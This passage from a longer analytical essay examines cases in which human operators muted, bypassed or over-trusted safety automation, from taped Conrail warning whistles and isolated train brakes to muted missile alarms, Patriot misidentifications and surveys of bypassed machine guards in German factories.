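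Joseph Lyons, Nhut Ho and colleagues surveyed 142 Air Force fighter pilots for *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016). They found that trust in the automatic system depended on the pilots' own attitudes, what they had learned about the system and the situation in which they would use it. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017), Ho, Lyons and colleagues reported on interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of the study. The pilots generally trusted the system and had welcomed it, though they kept a healthy scepticism. Its record, including the lives it had saved, mattered to them. Both studies rely on what pilots said about the system, which is weaker evidence than a record of how often they switched it off.

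By the early 2020s, Auto GCAS had saved more than ten F-16s and their pilots, according to published counts. In 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. These counts have the opposite bias to accident reports, because they include the successes and leave out any recoveries that pilots did not want. But an unconscious pilot in a diving aircraft would almost certainly have died without the system, so some of these cases are much clearer evidence of benefit than the simulation of the Togiak flight.

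Pilots' acceptance of Auto GCAS shows that people do not always reject a machine that overrides them, although rail crews have bypassed automatic brakes. Pilots may accept the system because it rarely acts without need, because it interrupts them for only a few seconds, or because it protects their own lives, and their acceptance does not show which of these reasons matter. An equally accurate device that stopped a mission altogether, or protected somebody else, might be less welcome.

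## Rail: a taped whistle and a bypassed brake

Auto GCAS takes over a fighter for only a few seconds, but an automatic train brake can stop a train for minutes, delay the trains behind it and require the driver to report the stop. Train crews have bypassed such brakes, and muted the warnings meant to prompt a driver to brake, even in cases where investigators found nothing wrong with the equipment.

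### The whistle at Chase

On 4 January 1987, an engineer (train driver) and a brakeman left a yard in Baltimore with three coupled locomotives and no cars. They worked for Conrail, a freight railroad, but were using a line owned by Amtrak, the passenger railroad. Near Chase, Maryland, four tracks narrowed to two before a river bridge. One signal there required the crew to slow to 30 mph and the next required them to stop, because an Amtrak train was coming up behind them on the adjacent track.

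The engineer did not slow down for the first signal, and was travelling at about 64 mph when he braked for the second. The locomotives ran through the junction and stopped in front of the passenger train, which was going 120 to 125 mph when its engineer braked. The passenger train's engineer and 15 passengers died, and the collision injured 174 other people.

According to the NTSB's *Rear-end Collision of Amtrak Passenger Train 94, the Colonial* (1988), a display in the Conrail cab repeated the signals beside the track. Whenever the display changed to a signal that required the train to slow down or stop, the engineer had to press and release a pedal. If he didn't, a shrill air whistle sounded at 95 to 105 decibels. Investigators found duct tape wrapped tightly around the whistle's opening. They could not hear the whistle over an adjacent locomotive's idling engine, but it sounded at its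 normal volume once they slit the tape.

Someone had also bypassed the "deadman" control, a second foot pedal that applies the brakes if the engineer stops pressing it. No automatic brake backed up the whistle, so an engineer who missed a signal and heard nothing could continue at full speed.

The board's probable cause included the engineer's impairment from marijuana, the failure of Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to require automatic backup devices, and Conrail's failure to use them. The board listed the muted whistle as a contributing factor, along with the brakeman's failure to watch the signals, the crew's failure to test the equipment and weak federal oversight. The tape therefore explains only part of the accident. An attentive crew could have seen the stop signal from more than 5,000 feet away and stopped in time without the whistle, although the whistle was there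 for crews who weren't paying attention.

Nobody established who applied the tape, or when. The last recorded test of that locomotive's cab signals was on 16 December, nearly three weeks earlier. The crew could have taped the whistle themselves in a few minutes, since the cover in front of it was held on by six latches. The engineer said the whistle made only a faint sound when he tested it.

If the crew did not know that somebody else had taped the whistle, they may have been worse off than with no whistle at all. The NTSB suggests that the engineer may have been relying on the whistle to alert him to signal changes. If so, he would have taken its silence to mean that no signal needed his attention, which is reliance in Meyer's sense.

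The engineer may also have cut out the deadman control by mistake. On about three-quarters of Conrail's road locomotives, the valve that disconnects the cab signals was in a compartment in the nose. On this model, the valve in that compartment was for the deadman control. The engineer said that when the whistle failed to sound, he assumed the cab signals were disconnected and turned a valve to restore them. The board thought he might have turned the deadman valve instead.

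After the accident, federal inspectors reportedly found "six to eight" more taped whistles on Conrail locomotives in various places. A Conrail manager recalled 6 to 10 cases in which somebody had removed the whistle altogether. The Chase locomotive was therefore not unique, but the rate is unknown without the number of locomotives the inspectors examined.

The motive for taping the whistle is uncertain too. The board says only that the whistle had to be loud enough to hear over the engine and could at times be irritating. Its report gives no sign that the whistle sounded without cause. The whistle may sometimes have been a nuisance alarm for an engineer who had already seen the signal and was slow to press the pedal, but the obvious complaint is the noise.

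### A rag at Ramsey, and the missing brake

The NTSB had investigated a muted whistle before. In March 1979, a Union Pacific freight train ran into the back of another near Ramsey, Wyoming, killing two crew members. A brakeman had muted the whistle with a rag before a different crew took over the train, and that crew passed a restrictive signal before the collision. As with the inhibit switch in Alaska, silencing the warning also took its protection away from other people.

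Union Pacific's whistle wasn't connected to an automatic brake either. The board recommended a brake that would apply whenever an engineer failed to acknowledge a more restrictive signal, and Union Pacific installed it. A crew now gains very little by muting the whistle, because the train will stop if they miss the signal.

Conrail, by contrast, had given up automatic braking on its freight locomotives on the Amtrak line. Until 1981, its electric locomotives there had automatic train control, which brakes the train if the engineer does not obey a restrictive signal. Conrail then replaced them with diesels that had only the display and the whistle, which let it use the same freight fleet across its whole network and save a substantial amount of money.

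The board had recommended automatic control for every train on the line in 1978, and Amtrak proposed this in 1979. The other railroads that used the line objected to the cost, and Conrail argued that sudden heavy braking could derail freight trains. Amtrak left the requirement out of a new proposal in 1982.

Before the Chase accident, an organisation gave up the automatic brake for cost and convenience, and an unknown person then taped over the whistle. Losing the brake made taping the whistle far more dangerous, because by 1987 the whistle was the only device on the locomotive that responded when an engineer missed a signal.

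After the accident, Conrail began replacing the air whistle with an electronic warble that it described as less irritating and impossible to disable, and it added an automatic brake. By December 1987 it had converted 841 of its 1,583 road locomotives. The federal government ordered automatic train control for all trains between Washington and Boston by 1990.

### The brake at Wootton Bassett

An automatic brake is harder to ignore than a whistle, but a crew can still bypass it. In *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016), the UK's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB) describes how a steam train came to stop across a main-line junction on 7 March 2015. Nobody was hurt. The train was a West Coast Railways charter from Bristol, with 13 coaches behind a 1947 locomotive called Tangmere.

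Tangmere had two modern safety systems:

- The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn when the train approaches a signal at caution or danger, or certain speed restrictions. On Tangmere, the driver had 2.7 seconds to press a button. If he didn't, the brakes applied and stayed on for at least 59 seconds after he finally responded. The rules then required him to stop the train and call the signaller.
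- The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. It does not depend on the driver's having noticed anything.

Both systems worked the brakes through the same valve. A tap near the cab floor, called the isolating cock, locked that valve so that neither system could apply the brakes. The horn, lights and displays kept working.

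At about 17:24, the train passed a magnet that triggered a warning for a temporary speed restriction. The driver took 4.1 seconds to respond, and the brakes came on. He indicated this to the fireman, who tends the fire on a steam locomotive. The fireman crossed the cab and opened the isolating cock. The brakes released about 12 seconds after they had come on, and the train had slowed by only 8 mph.

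During those 12 seconds the horn sounded again, this time for a yellow signal, which meant the next signal might be red. The driver pressed the button within half a second but thought this warning was also for the speed restriction. He was focused on getting rid of the brake application and never saw the yellow signal. A misplaced sign for the speed restriction may have added to the confusion.

The next signal was red. The train passed a TPWS sensor on the approach at about 53 mph, when the limit was 45. This triggered a brake demand, but the cock was still open, so the brakes did not apply. The driver saw the red signal too late, braked, and stopped about 550 metres beyond it. An express from Swansea had cleared the junction 44 seconds before he passed the signal.

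RAIB calculated that, with the cock closed, the steam train would still have overrun the signal by about 420 metres, because its old locomotive and coaches braked poorly by modern standards. But it would have stopped short of the line that the express had used, so a working TPWS would have removed the possibility of a collision with the express.

### One tap, two protections

The crew wanted to cancel a single brake application, but the cock they used also disabled the system that would have slowed them for the red signal. Neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood this. The danger of isolating AWS was well known in the industry, and an inquiry into the 1997 Southall crash, which killed seven people, had drawn attention to it.

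Nothing in the cab made the loss obvious. The horn and displays still worked, so the crew could go on responding to warnings as if the brakes would still back them up. Somebody could discover the loss only by looking at the cock or noticing that the brakes had failed to apply.

The timing made matters worse. Crews bypass a brake when it applies, and this one had applied because the driver was already slow to notice something. Dealing with the brake then distracted him as he passed the most important signal. A hurried bypass can therefore cause the kind of mistake that the disabled system exists to correct.

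### Why crews opened the tap

*Dangerous occurrence at Wootton Bassett junction, Wiltshire*, RAIB's early notice about the incident, reported no evidence of a malfunction in the signals, AWS or TPWS. The brakes applied, as designed, because the driver responded late to a warning. But the warning was a nuisance alarm, because it was for an 85 mph limit and the train was doing 59 mph and was not allowed to exceed 75 mph.

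The crew released the brakes to avoid a delay. The driver knew that a steam train takes some time to get moving again and that stopping would probably hold up other trains. According to RAIB, steam crews were particularly worried about such delays, possibly because they knew of earlier brake applications that had stopped a steam train and disrupted the line for a long time.

In the cost rule, C was large and immediate, and L looked close to zero to the crew because the train was already well below the speed limit. They did not know they were also giving up the other brake, so they left its value out of L.

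Unnecessary stops were common on Tangmere because drivers had trouble hearing the horn. The horn's makers rated it at 90 to 95 decibels. In another steam locomotive, RAIB measured 89 to 91 decibels of background noise during acceleration. Under industry guidance, an alarm should generally be 15 to 25 decibels louder than its surroundings, but the standard for AWS capped the horn at 95 decibels.

The engineer who checked the installation in 2003 noted that the horn was too quiet in some driving conditions but that a flashing light made up for it. On the day of the incident, steam and condensation obscured the windscreen, so the driver had his head out of the side window, where he could not see the light or hear the horn well.

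The whistle on Conrail's locomotives was loud enough to irritate people, and the horn on Tangmere was too quiet to hear reliably. Both devices may have detected signals perfectly. A more audible horn would have prevented many of Tangmere's brake applications, and so removed much of the crews' reason for using the cock, without changing what the system detected.

### How often they did it

Witnesses disagreed about how common the practice was. Some denied that it was accepted, while others' estimates ranged from two or three times in several years to nearly every journey. The locomotive's data recorder gives better evidence, but West Coast Railways could supply recordings for only three other days on the main line. On two of those days, crews had used the cock to bypass brake applications, three times in total and always in passenger service.

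On 7 March itself, somebody had used it twice at the depot in Bristol before the driver in the incident took over. The outbound fireman said he opened it the first time, at his driver's request. The outbound driver was still at the controls the second time, but the fireman in the incident had come on duty by then, and the driver could not recall who had opened it. The practice was therefore not confined to one crew, and RAIB concluded that it had "almost certainly become an accepted practice" among some of those who worked on Tangmere. The three days of recordings may not be typical, because nobody knew why the company had kept them, and a few days on one locomotive can't show how common bypassing is elsewhere.

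The safeguards that should have revealed the habit had lapsed. The rules required a seal on the cock, so that a broken seal would show someone had opened it, and required drivers to check the seal before carrying passengers. The examiner who inspected Tangmere before the journey said he had fitted a numbered plastic seal, but the fireman said there was none. The driver said that in his experience the cock was never sealed, and the outbound driver said he did not look.

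Crews also had a legitimate reason to break the seal, because they had to open the cock when another locomotive was towing Tangmere. A missing seal was therefore normal and not evidence of misuse. The examiner had not recorded the seal numbers, so the broken seals he said he found in the cab that night could not show when somebody had opened the cock. If most broken seals have an innocent explanation, managers will stop asking about them unless they can trace each one.

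The data recorder channel that monitored the cock had not worked for at least ten months. The company did not routinely examine the recordings, although RAIB could identify bypassed brake applications from the other channels.

West Coast Railways had also stopped sending an inspector on every steam journey. Engineers had approved placing the cock within the fireman's reach, noting that an inspector normally travelled in the cab and that the cock had a wire seal. By 2015 neither was true, but the cock was still in the same place.

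### Making it harder to bypass

Network Rail, which runs the tracks, suspended West Coast Railways for about five weeks in April and May 2015. The company began logging seal numbers, investigating the removal of seals and examining at least one recording a year for each driver. Then, on 2 October 2015, another of its firemen interfered with a brake on a different locomotive, near Doncaster.

The locomotive was slowly pushing one empty coach past a signal. The signal turned red when the coach passed it, as it should, and the locomotive behind then triggered TPWS. Crews normally switched TPWS off for such movements to avoid this, but the driver had forgotten. He stopped and called the signaller, with his back to the controls. While he was talking, the fireman reset the safety equipment by switching it off and on again, released the brakes, which had been on for about 40 seconds, and set the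 train moving.

This brake application was a false alarm, since the train was in no danger, and the crew may well have known it. The fireman said he knew he should not have bypassed the brake and did so to save time. He did not say he distrusted the system. The driver was already making the call that would have let them continue properly.

The rail regulator then banned the company's steam trains until the company had fitted their locomotives with an effective way to prevent such interference. In early 2016 the regulator stopped all the company's trains for more than a month because of wider concerns about how its managers handled safety. The company promised to put inspectors back on most steam charters and to try cameras in the cabs. A new national standard also required that switching the equipment off and on should not cancel a brake application, but it applied only to new or upgraded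 installations.

Nearly all these measures made it harder to bypass the brake or easier to detect when crews did, but they did little about the delay that made crews want to bypass it. A steam train still takes a long time to restart, and the revised standard kept the 95-decibel cap, so RAIB warned that steam crews might still miss the horn. Seals and inspectors had been used before but had lapsed. The new controls will work as long as the company enforces them, whereas a horn that drivers could always hear would reduce the temptation to bypass the brake even under a lax manager.

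### Fort Totten: too many alarms

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The train-detection equipment had failed to register the stopped train, so the automatic control system let the second train approach as if the line were clear. The NTSB found that the controllers who oversaw the network had been receiving large numbers of routine alarms. Among so many, an alarm about a dangerous fault would have looked much like one about a trivial fault.

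This is much closer to the cry-wolf effect than anything known about Chase or Wootton Bassett. Obeying a single alarm might have been little trouble for the controllers, but they could not practically investigate them all, and experience gave them no reason to single any one out. Fewer and more informative alarms could have helped them. The same improvement would have spared Tangmere's driver a pointless warning about a speed limit he was already observing, but it would not have made his crew more willing to sit through a stop once the brakes had come on.

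## Air defence: muted missile alarms, discounted warnings and false targets

A missile flying just above the sea may come into view only about a minute before it hits, so a warship's crew depends heavily on its warning systems. Yet crews have muted or disbelieved these warnings. Air defence crews have also made the opposite mistake, firing at friendly aircraft that a computer had labelled as missiles.

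### The muted alarm on USS Stark

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at USS Stark, an American frigate on patrol in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and the attack was apparently a mistake.

The Stark had an electronic-warfare console that detected radar signals from aircraft and missiles. If it recognised an incoming missile, it was supposed to show a symbol on a screen and sound an alarm. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the main operator had turned the sound off. He said later that the alarm went off too easily and distracted him from analysing other signals. His explanation includes both causes of disabling, false alarms and interruption, but it isn't clear which mattered more to him.

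Turning the sound back on might not have saved anyone. Neither of the console's two operators saw a missile symbol, so the console may never have recognised the missiles, and there might have been no alarm to hear. The U.S. Naval Institute account suggests that the console's library of radar signals may have been faulty or out of date, or that the pilot may have tried to jam it. But the operator may also have missed a symbol while looking away briefly to answer an officer, in which case he could have heard an alarm.

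An alarm might also have come too late. An Exocet finds its target with its own radar, and some analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says* thought the missiles had switched on their radars only in the last seconds. The ship's best remaining defence was chaff, a cloud of metal strips that gives a missile's radar a false target. A sailor had to go on deck to arm the chaff launchers, which took about 45 seconds, and did so only in the last minute or so before the first missile hit. If the equipment still worked after that hit, a late alarm might have prompted the crew to fire chaff against the second missile, which arrived 20 to 30 seconds after the first.

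The 1987 investigation report released by the U.S. Navy (2018) is heavily redacted, including many findings about the sensors and weapons. But the remaining findings and the Naval Institute's account show that the crew had other warnings.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 20:15 | The captain learns that an Iraqi aircraft is heading south and tells the tactical action officer to watch it closely |
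| 21:02 | The aircraft's radar locks on to the ship for several seconds |
| 21:03 | A radar operator asks to send the standard radio warning, and the officer tells him to wait |
| 21:05 | The aircraft turns towards the ship from 32.5 nautical miles away, and nobody notices |
| 21:07 | The pilot fires the first missile, and a lookout reports a bright light on the horizon |
| 21:08 | The crew radios the pilot twice, and he fires the second missile |
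| 21:09 | The lookout reports an inbound missile, but the report does not reach the officer before the first missile hits |

The tactical action officer was in charge of the ship's defence while the captain was in his cabin. The investigation found that the officer gave little or no credence to the possibility of an attack. Iraqi aircraft had flown about 330 such missions in the previous nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. The aircraft flew over American warships every day, and the crews of American radar aircraft called them "strike support" rather than hostile.

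The aircraft were real, armed and looking for ships to attack, so these were not false alarms in the usual sense. But the Americans could draw the same lesson from each harmless flight as from a false alarm. The flights were weaker evidence of safety than they must have seemed. Even if all 330 missions had passed close to an American ship, the chance of an attack on any one flight could still have been nearly 1 in 100. A February briefing for the Stark on the rules of engagement, which govern when a crew may fire, had included a warning that a deliberate attack was unlikely but that an indiscriminate one was a significant danger.

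### The gun that stayed in stand-by

The Stark also had a Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun with its own radar that could track and shoot down a missile automatically. The captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept it in manual mode because in automatic it might fire at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile. His reason differed from the console operator's, since a false alarm from an automatic gun could have killed a friendly pilot rather than just wasting a few seconds of the operator's attention.

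Industry sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark’s Failure to Detect Missile* doubted Brindel's reasoning. They said a crew could program the gun to look only for objects moving as fast as a missile. If that is right, that setting could have kept most of the protection while greatly reducing the risk to aircraft.

Fear of hitting a friend does not fully explain why the gun never fired. Brindel said the crew was switching it from manual to automatic when the first missile hit, but the U.S. Navy found that it had stayed in stand-by, a lower state of readiness, throughout the attack. Its operator had left for the toilet about 20 minutes earlier without telling the officers in charge, and had not returned. The gun had also sometimes failed one of its tests, and the crew had not practised firing it since March. The missiles approached near the edge of the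 area it could cover, and the ship never turned to give it a clearer shot.

### Glasgow's warning and HMS Sheffield

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine aircraft flew in low towards the British fleet, climbed briefly to use their radar and each fired an Exocet missile. One hit the destroyer HMS Sheffield. According to Hansard (2001), the record of the British Parliament, the attack killed 20 of the crew and injured 26. Unlike the Stark, Sheffield received a clear and correct warning several minutes before the missile hit.

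A minister's answer in Hansard (2000) gives the official timeline of the attack on HMS Sheffield. About 13 minutes before impact, the aircraft carrier Invincible detected a distant contact that could have been the Argentine aircraft. The British had seen many spurious radar contacts over the previous few days, and they judged this one spurious too. About six minutes before impact, the destroyer HMS Glasgow picked up the attackers' radar and alerted the fleet, which gave Sheffield five minutes' warning. Glasgow went to action stations and fired chaff, but Sheffield did neither.

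Some of the evidence supports reading this as a simple case of the cry-wolf effect. In Hansard (1986), another minister told Parliament that spurious contacts on previous days had contributed to "some doubt as to the validity of the contacts". Sheffield's air-warfare officer, Nick Batho, gave a similar account in a 2006 statement, retold in STRASAM's *The Attack on HMS Sheffield in the Falklands War*. He recalled many reports of the attackers' type of radar, all of which had turned out to be British Sea Harriers, and said they had made everyone more sceptical.

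Naval Gazing's *The Falklands War Part 9* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, adds that this radar closely resembled that of another Argentine aircraft, the Mirage III. Unusual atmospheric conditions that day also created false tracks on radar screens, some quite realistic. The two ministers mentioned false contacts only from earlier days. A contributor to an online forum thread, *HMS Sheffield*, reports that the task group's commander, Admiral Woodward, also recalled several false alarms that day.

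But Glasgow had been through the same run of false alarms and still acted. So had a third destroyer, HMS Coventry, which also picked up signs of the attack and fired chaff, according to *Our War*, a page on the HMS Coventry D118 website. Glasgow and Coventry had detected the attackers with their own equipment, but Sheffield was sending an urgent signal to another ship by satellite, and the transmitter drowned out its radar-warning receiver, so its crew had only Glasgow's report to go on.

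The missing detection may also have influenced the decision aboard Invincible. Naval Gazing, summarising the official history in a comment below the post, says that the officer coordinating air defence there refused to confirm Glasgow's warning mainly because no second ship had detected the aircraft. Sheffield was the obvious ship to do so. If Coventry did detect the aircraft, her report may not have reached him in time. He was right to cross-check a doubtful warning, but a ship's silence is evidence that there is no threat only if her receiver is working.

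False alarms also play little part in Batho's explanation of why he fired no chaff. He had left the operations room during his watch, which he later called a serious error of judgement, and returned shortly before the missile hit. He wrote that he held back because the ship's 48 chaff rockets were enough for only three defensive patterns of 16, and because he expected an attack with ordinary bombs. Intelligence reports had stated that Argentina had not managed to fit Exocets to its aircraft. Batho was writing 24 years later and had been publicly blamed for the loss, so his account is weaker evidence than a record made at the time.

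The Ministry of Defence published the findings of the navy's board of inquiry in 2006 (MercoPress, *Findings into the loss of HMS Sheffield become public*, 2006) and a fuller version in 2017. The board criticised the crew's failure to act on Glasgow's warning, as well as the ship's equipment and training, and found two officers negligent. The navy took no disciplinary action. Ministers who stressed the false contacts therefore gave a gentler explanation than the board had.

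Earlier false contacts were one reason, and probably an important one, why Invincible dismissed the first contact, and they made Sheffield's officers more doubtful of Glasgow's report. But the blocked receiver, the mistaken intelligence and the absence of a key officer could each have delayed the response even if the fleet had never had a false alarm. Believing the warning might not have saved Sheffield either. Her missiles were designed for higher targets, so her best chance was probably chaff.

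### Patriot crews who trusted the label

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defence system made the opposite error and acted on false targets. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. The crew can authorise each launch or let the system fire automatically.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as the battery's. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types in use worldwide. The battery also sent the Tornado an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received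 no reply, probably because of a fault on the aircraft.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They also lacked communications equipment that would have given them a wider picture of the air traffic. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

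On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was tracking his aircraft and fired a missile at what turned out to be a Patriot battery. The missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody. Like the Patriot crews, the pilot had acted on a warning that wrongly identified friendly forces as hostile.

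The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said in its 2005 report on Patriot that real targets had been rare. Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first month of the war. Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to occur.

Suppose the system wrongly labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every million observations. Over three million observations, it would produce three false labels. If it also detected all nine real attacks, 75% of its missile labels would be true. A crew that always obeyed would usually be right, but would still fire at three friendly aircraft. People can easily come to trust a system with that record, and their trust would be most dangerous when the label was wrong.

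The panel criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and recommended giving crews more oversight and control. It also found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly. Commanders tightened firing practice after the deaths, which made crews less likely to fire on a mislabelled target. But an extra check takes time, and a real missile could arrive before the crew finished it.

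The Patriot deaths involved automation bias, but the crews had not necessarily stopped thinking. The crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was flying towards them. They had been trained to believe the computer and had little other information to check it against. In the laboratory, too, people who could not check an alarm generally obeyed it if it was usually right.

### Little time, few attacks and two costly errors

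In the laboratory, cross-checking did more than anything else to protect people from bad alarms, but combat leaves less time for it. When crews can't check, they tend to act on what they already expect. The Stark's officers waited because they expected Iraqi aircraft to fly past, while the Patriot crew, who expected missiles and had learned to trust the computer, fired. Lack of time can therefore worsen both disuse and automation bias.

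A few minutes may be enough for a check if the crew has prepared for it. Sheffield had five minutes, but her satellite transmissions were blocking her receiver when Glasgow's warning came. A standing rule to stop transmitting after any such warning would have caused little disruption, and Batho said he had expected a colleague to stop the transmissions. The Patriot battery had only about a minute, but a working link to other units might have let its crew ask whether a friendly aircraft was there.

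Crews also have few real attacks to learn from. According to Hansard, the attack on Sheffield was the British fleet's first experience of an Argentine air-launched Exocet, and not all the ships understood the aircraft's tactics. A ship's crew may get its first genuine missile warning after dozens of false ones and never get another, whereas a nurse who ignores a genuine alarm may have another chance to learn which ones matter. Exercises can provide some of the missing experience, but only if they include friendly aircraft that look hostile, because a crew that trains only against simulated enemies learns to treat every warning as true.

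A mistaken response is also much more harmful than with most civilian alarms. Under the cost rule, if shooting down a friendly aircraft would be as bad as failing to stop a missile, the crew should fire only when the threat is more likely real than not. If wasting a pattern of chaff is only a hundredth as bad as losing the ship, they should fire chaff once the probability of a real threat reaches about 1%.

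Even chaff becomes riskier to waste as supplies run out. Sheffield carried enough for three patterns, so responding to three false alarms could have left the ship with none for a real attack. The officers therefore had a reason to be more careful about firing it after each false alarm, even if they trusted the next warning just as much. An observer could easily mistake that caution for a loss of trust.

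Memories of a missed attack can also make crews more likely to fire on a false target. The Navy changed its rules of engagement in the Gulf after the attack on the Stark. In July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner there, killing all 290 people on board, after its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The ship's equipment had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but some of the crew believed it was descending towards them, so their error was not automation bias. The deaths on the Stark had given every captain in the Gulf a strong reason not to wait, though this does not prove why the crew of the Vincennes fired.

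A crew can respond to a possible threat without firing. Three days before the attack on the Stark, an Iraqi Mirage approached another American ship, the destroyer Coontz. According to the U.S. Naval Institute account, the crew radioed the pilot when he was 39 miles away, turned the ship so that its weapons could bear, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The pilot never turned towards the ship, and the crew did not fire. These precautions would have been worthwhile even if an attack was very unlikely, because they harmed no one.

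## Surveys and usage records of bypassed safety devices

To find out how often people disable safety devices when no accident follows, researchers have to ask the people who work with the devices or check the switches. The largest body of this evidence comes from factory machines.

### Machine guards in German factories

A lathe or press often runs behind a door with an interlock. In a common design, a metal tongue on the door slides into a switch when the door closes, and the machine runs only while the tongue is in place. According to Ralf Apfeld's *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, operators usually bypass this interlock by unscrewing the tongue from the door and leaving it in the switch, which lets the machine run with the door open.

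German accident statistics had no code for a bypassed guard, and evidence of the bypass can disappear after an accident. Apfeld writes that investigators have found brand-new switches on dirty, corroded machines.

The country's accident insurers therefore ran their own study, which their umbrella body, now called DGUV, published in 2006. In 2004 they collected 940 questionnaires from people who knew metalworking firms. About 65% of the respondents were insurers' inspectors or company safety officers, and the rest were attending training courses. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37% of the protective devices on machines were bypassed, either permanently or for particular jobs. The company safety officers estimated just under a third.

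These are informed guesses, because nobody inspected a random sample of machines. Inspectors may remember the bad workshops best, while safety officers who are responsible for the guards have some reason to guess low. A DGUV press release also overstated the result. It said that at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines were affected, but the survey had asked about devices, and only in metalworking.

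The respondents also said, in their own words, why people bypass guards. The researchers sorted the answers into categories.

| Reason given | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| To save time or work faster | 353 | 22% |
| Convenience | 238 | 15% |
| Pressure of time or targets | 226 | 14% |
| Ignoring, underestimating or not knowing the danger | 179 | 11% |
| Poor ergonomics | 177 | 11% |
| To make setting-up or another mode of work easier | 153 | 10% |
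| To make the work easier | 122 | 8% |
| To raise output | 118 | 7% |
| Organisational obstacles and other reasons | 39 | 2% |

False alarms are not on the list. A door switch nearly always correctly detects whether the door is open, but the operator wants it open. Like the steam crew at Wootton Bassett, these operators were mostly avoiding a delay. Some complaints about needless stops may have been recorded as "poor ergonomics", but that category makes up only about a ninth of the answers.

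### Inside the workshops

In the second part of the study, inspectors filled in a longer questionnaire whenever they found a bypassed guard or were told of one. They documented 202 cases. More than half of the machines (58%) dated from 1995 or later. A bypass took about 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters needed no special tool or key. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown the operators how to do it.

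In nearly 60% of the cases the firm tolerated the bypass, and in about 14% it expected operators to work with the device bypassed. In terms of the three levels described earlier, many of these bypasses were already a crew's habit or a firm's policy.

On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), inspectors rated the danger from the bypass at 4.23 on average, while operators rated it at 2.53. DGUV treats the inspectors' rating as roughly correct and concludes that operators underestimate the risk. That is probably right, because on most days operators see nothing go wrong. But the study has no independent measure of the risk. There had been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the 202 machines, not all of them due to the bypass, and the inspectors examined no properly guarded machines for comparison.

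It is also hard to tell from these figures how much of the bypassing was reckless. For 30 to 40% of the machines whose guards had been bypassed for automatic running or setting-up, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Apfeld, summarising the same study, says that most of the machines with bypassed guards lacked safe arrangements for work by hand. Someone who has to watch a tool approach a workpiece, on a machine that won't move with the door open, can either bypass the guard or leave the job undone, and the designer or the buyer is at fault for that.

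Yet a guard bypassed for a good reason can stay bypassed after that reason has passed. When people bypassed a guard for a particular task, they left it bypassed for normal automatic running in 69% of cases. The Alaskan pilots had the same problem with their terrain alerts. A survey that counts bypassed guards doesn't distinguish a fitter who needs the door open for ten minutes from an operator who never closes it again, and one person may do both.

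### A second survey

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) reports a newer survey, from 2020 to 2022, with 839 respondents, most of them safety professionals. They estimated that guards were bypassed on 27.2% of machines, temporarily on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Most respondents (57%) thought that bypassing had declined over the past decade. The 27.2% is not directly comparable with the earlier study's 37%, because the new survey asked about machines instead of devices and covered many more industries. In wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier study, the estimate was 39.6%. The two surveys therefore provide no good evidence of a decline in metalworking.

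Bypassing varied with the type of guard. About 45% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as interlocked doors, but only 15% said so of devices such as light barriers, which stop the machine when someone reaches through a beam. DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. A light barrier leaves the work visible and gives the operator nothing to open and shut, so working with it takes less effort, even though it protects against much the same injury.

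Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, against 22.9% elsewhere, and were about twice as likely to know of an accident that bypassing had caused (36.8% against 17.9%). DGUV sees this as a sign of managers' "huge influence", but there could be other explanations. A firm that buys awkward machines may end up with both more bypassing and more resigned managers, and a respondent who knows a workshop well will hear about both the tolerance and the accidents. DGUV also recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars and social media, which probably attracted people already concerned about the problem.

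### Scoring the incentive to bypass

The 2006 study led the insurers' research institute, IFA, to develop a method for predicting which guards people will bypass. It starts from the work and not from the guard. IFA's *A new app* (2018) sets out the procedure:

1. List the machine's modes of operation, such as automatic running, setting-up and servicing, and the tasks that people carry out in each.
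2. For each task and each guard, ask whether the mode permits the task and whether a person can do it without bypassing the guard. If either answer is no, the machine is unsafe, and the remaining scores don't matter.
3. Otherwise, list what a person would gain by bypassing the guard, such as speed, a better view, less effort or fewer interruptions.
4. Rate each gain as none, minor or substantial. Even a minor gain counts as an incentive.

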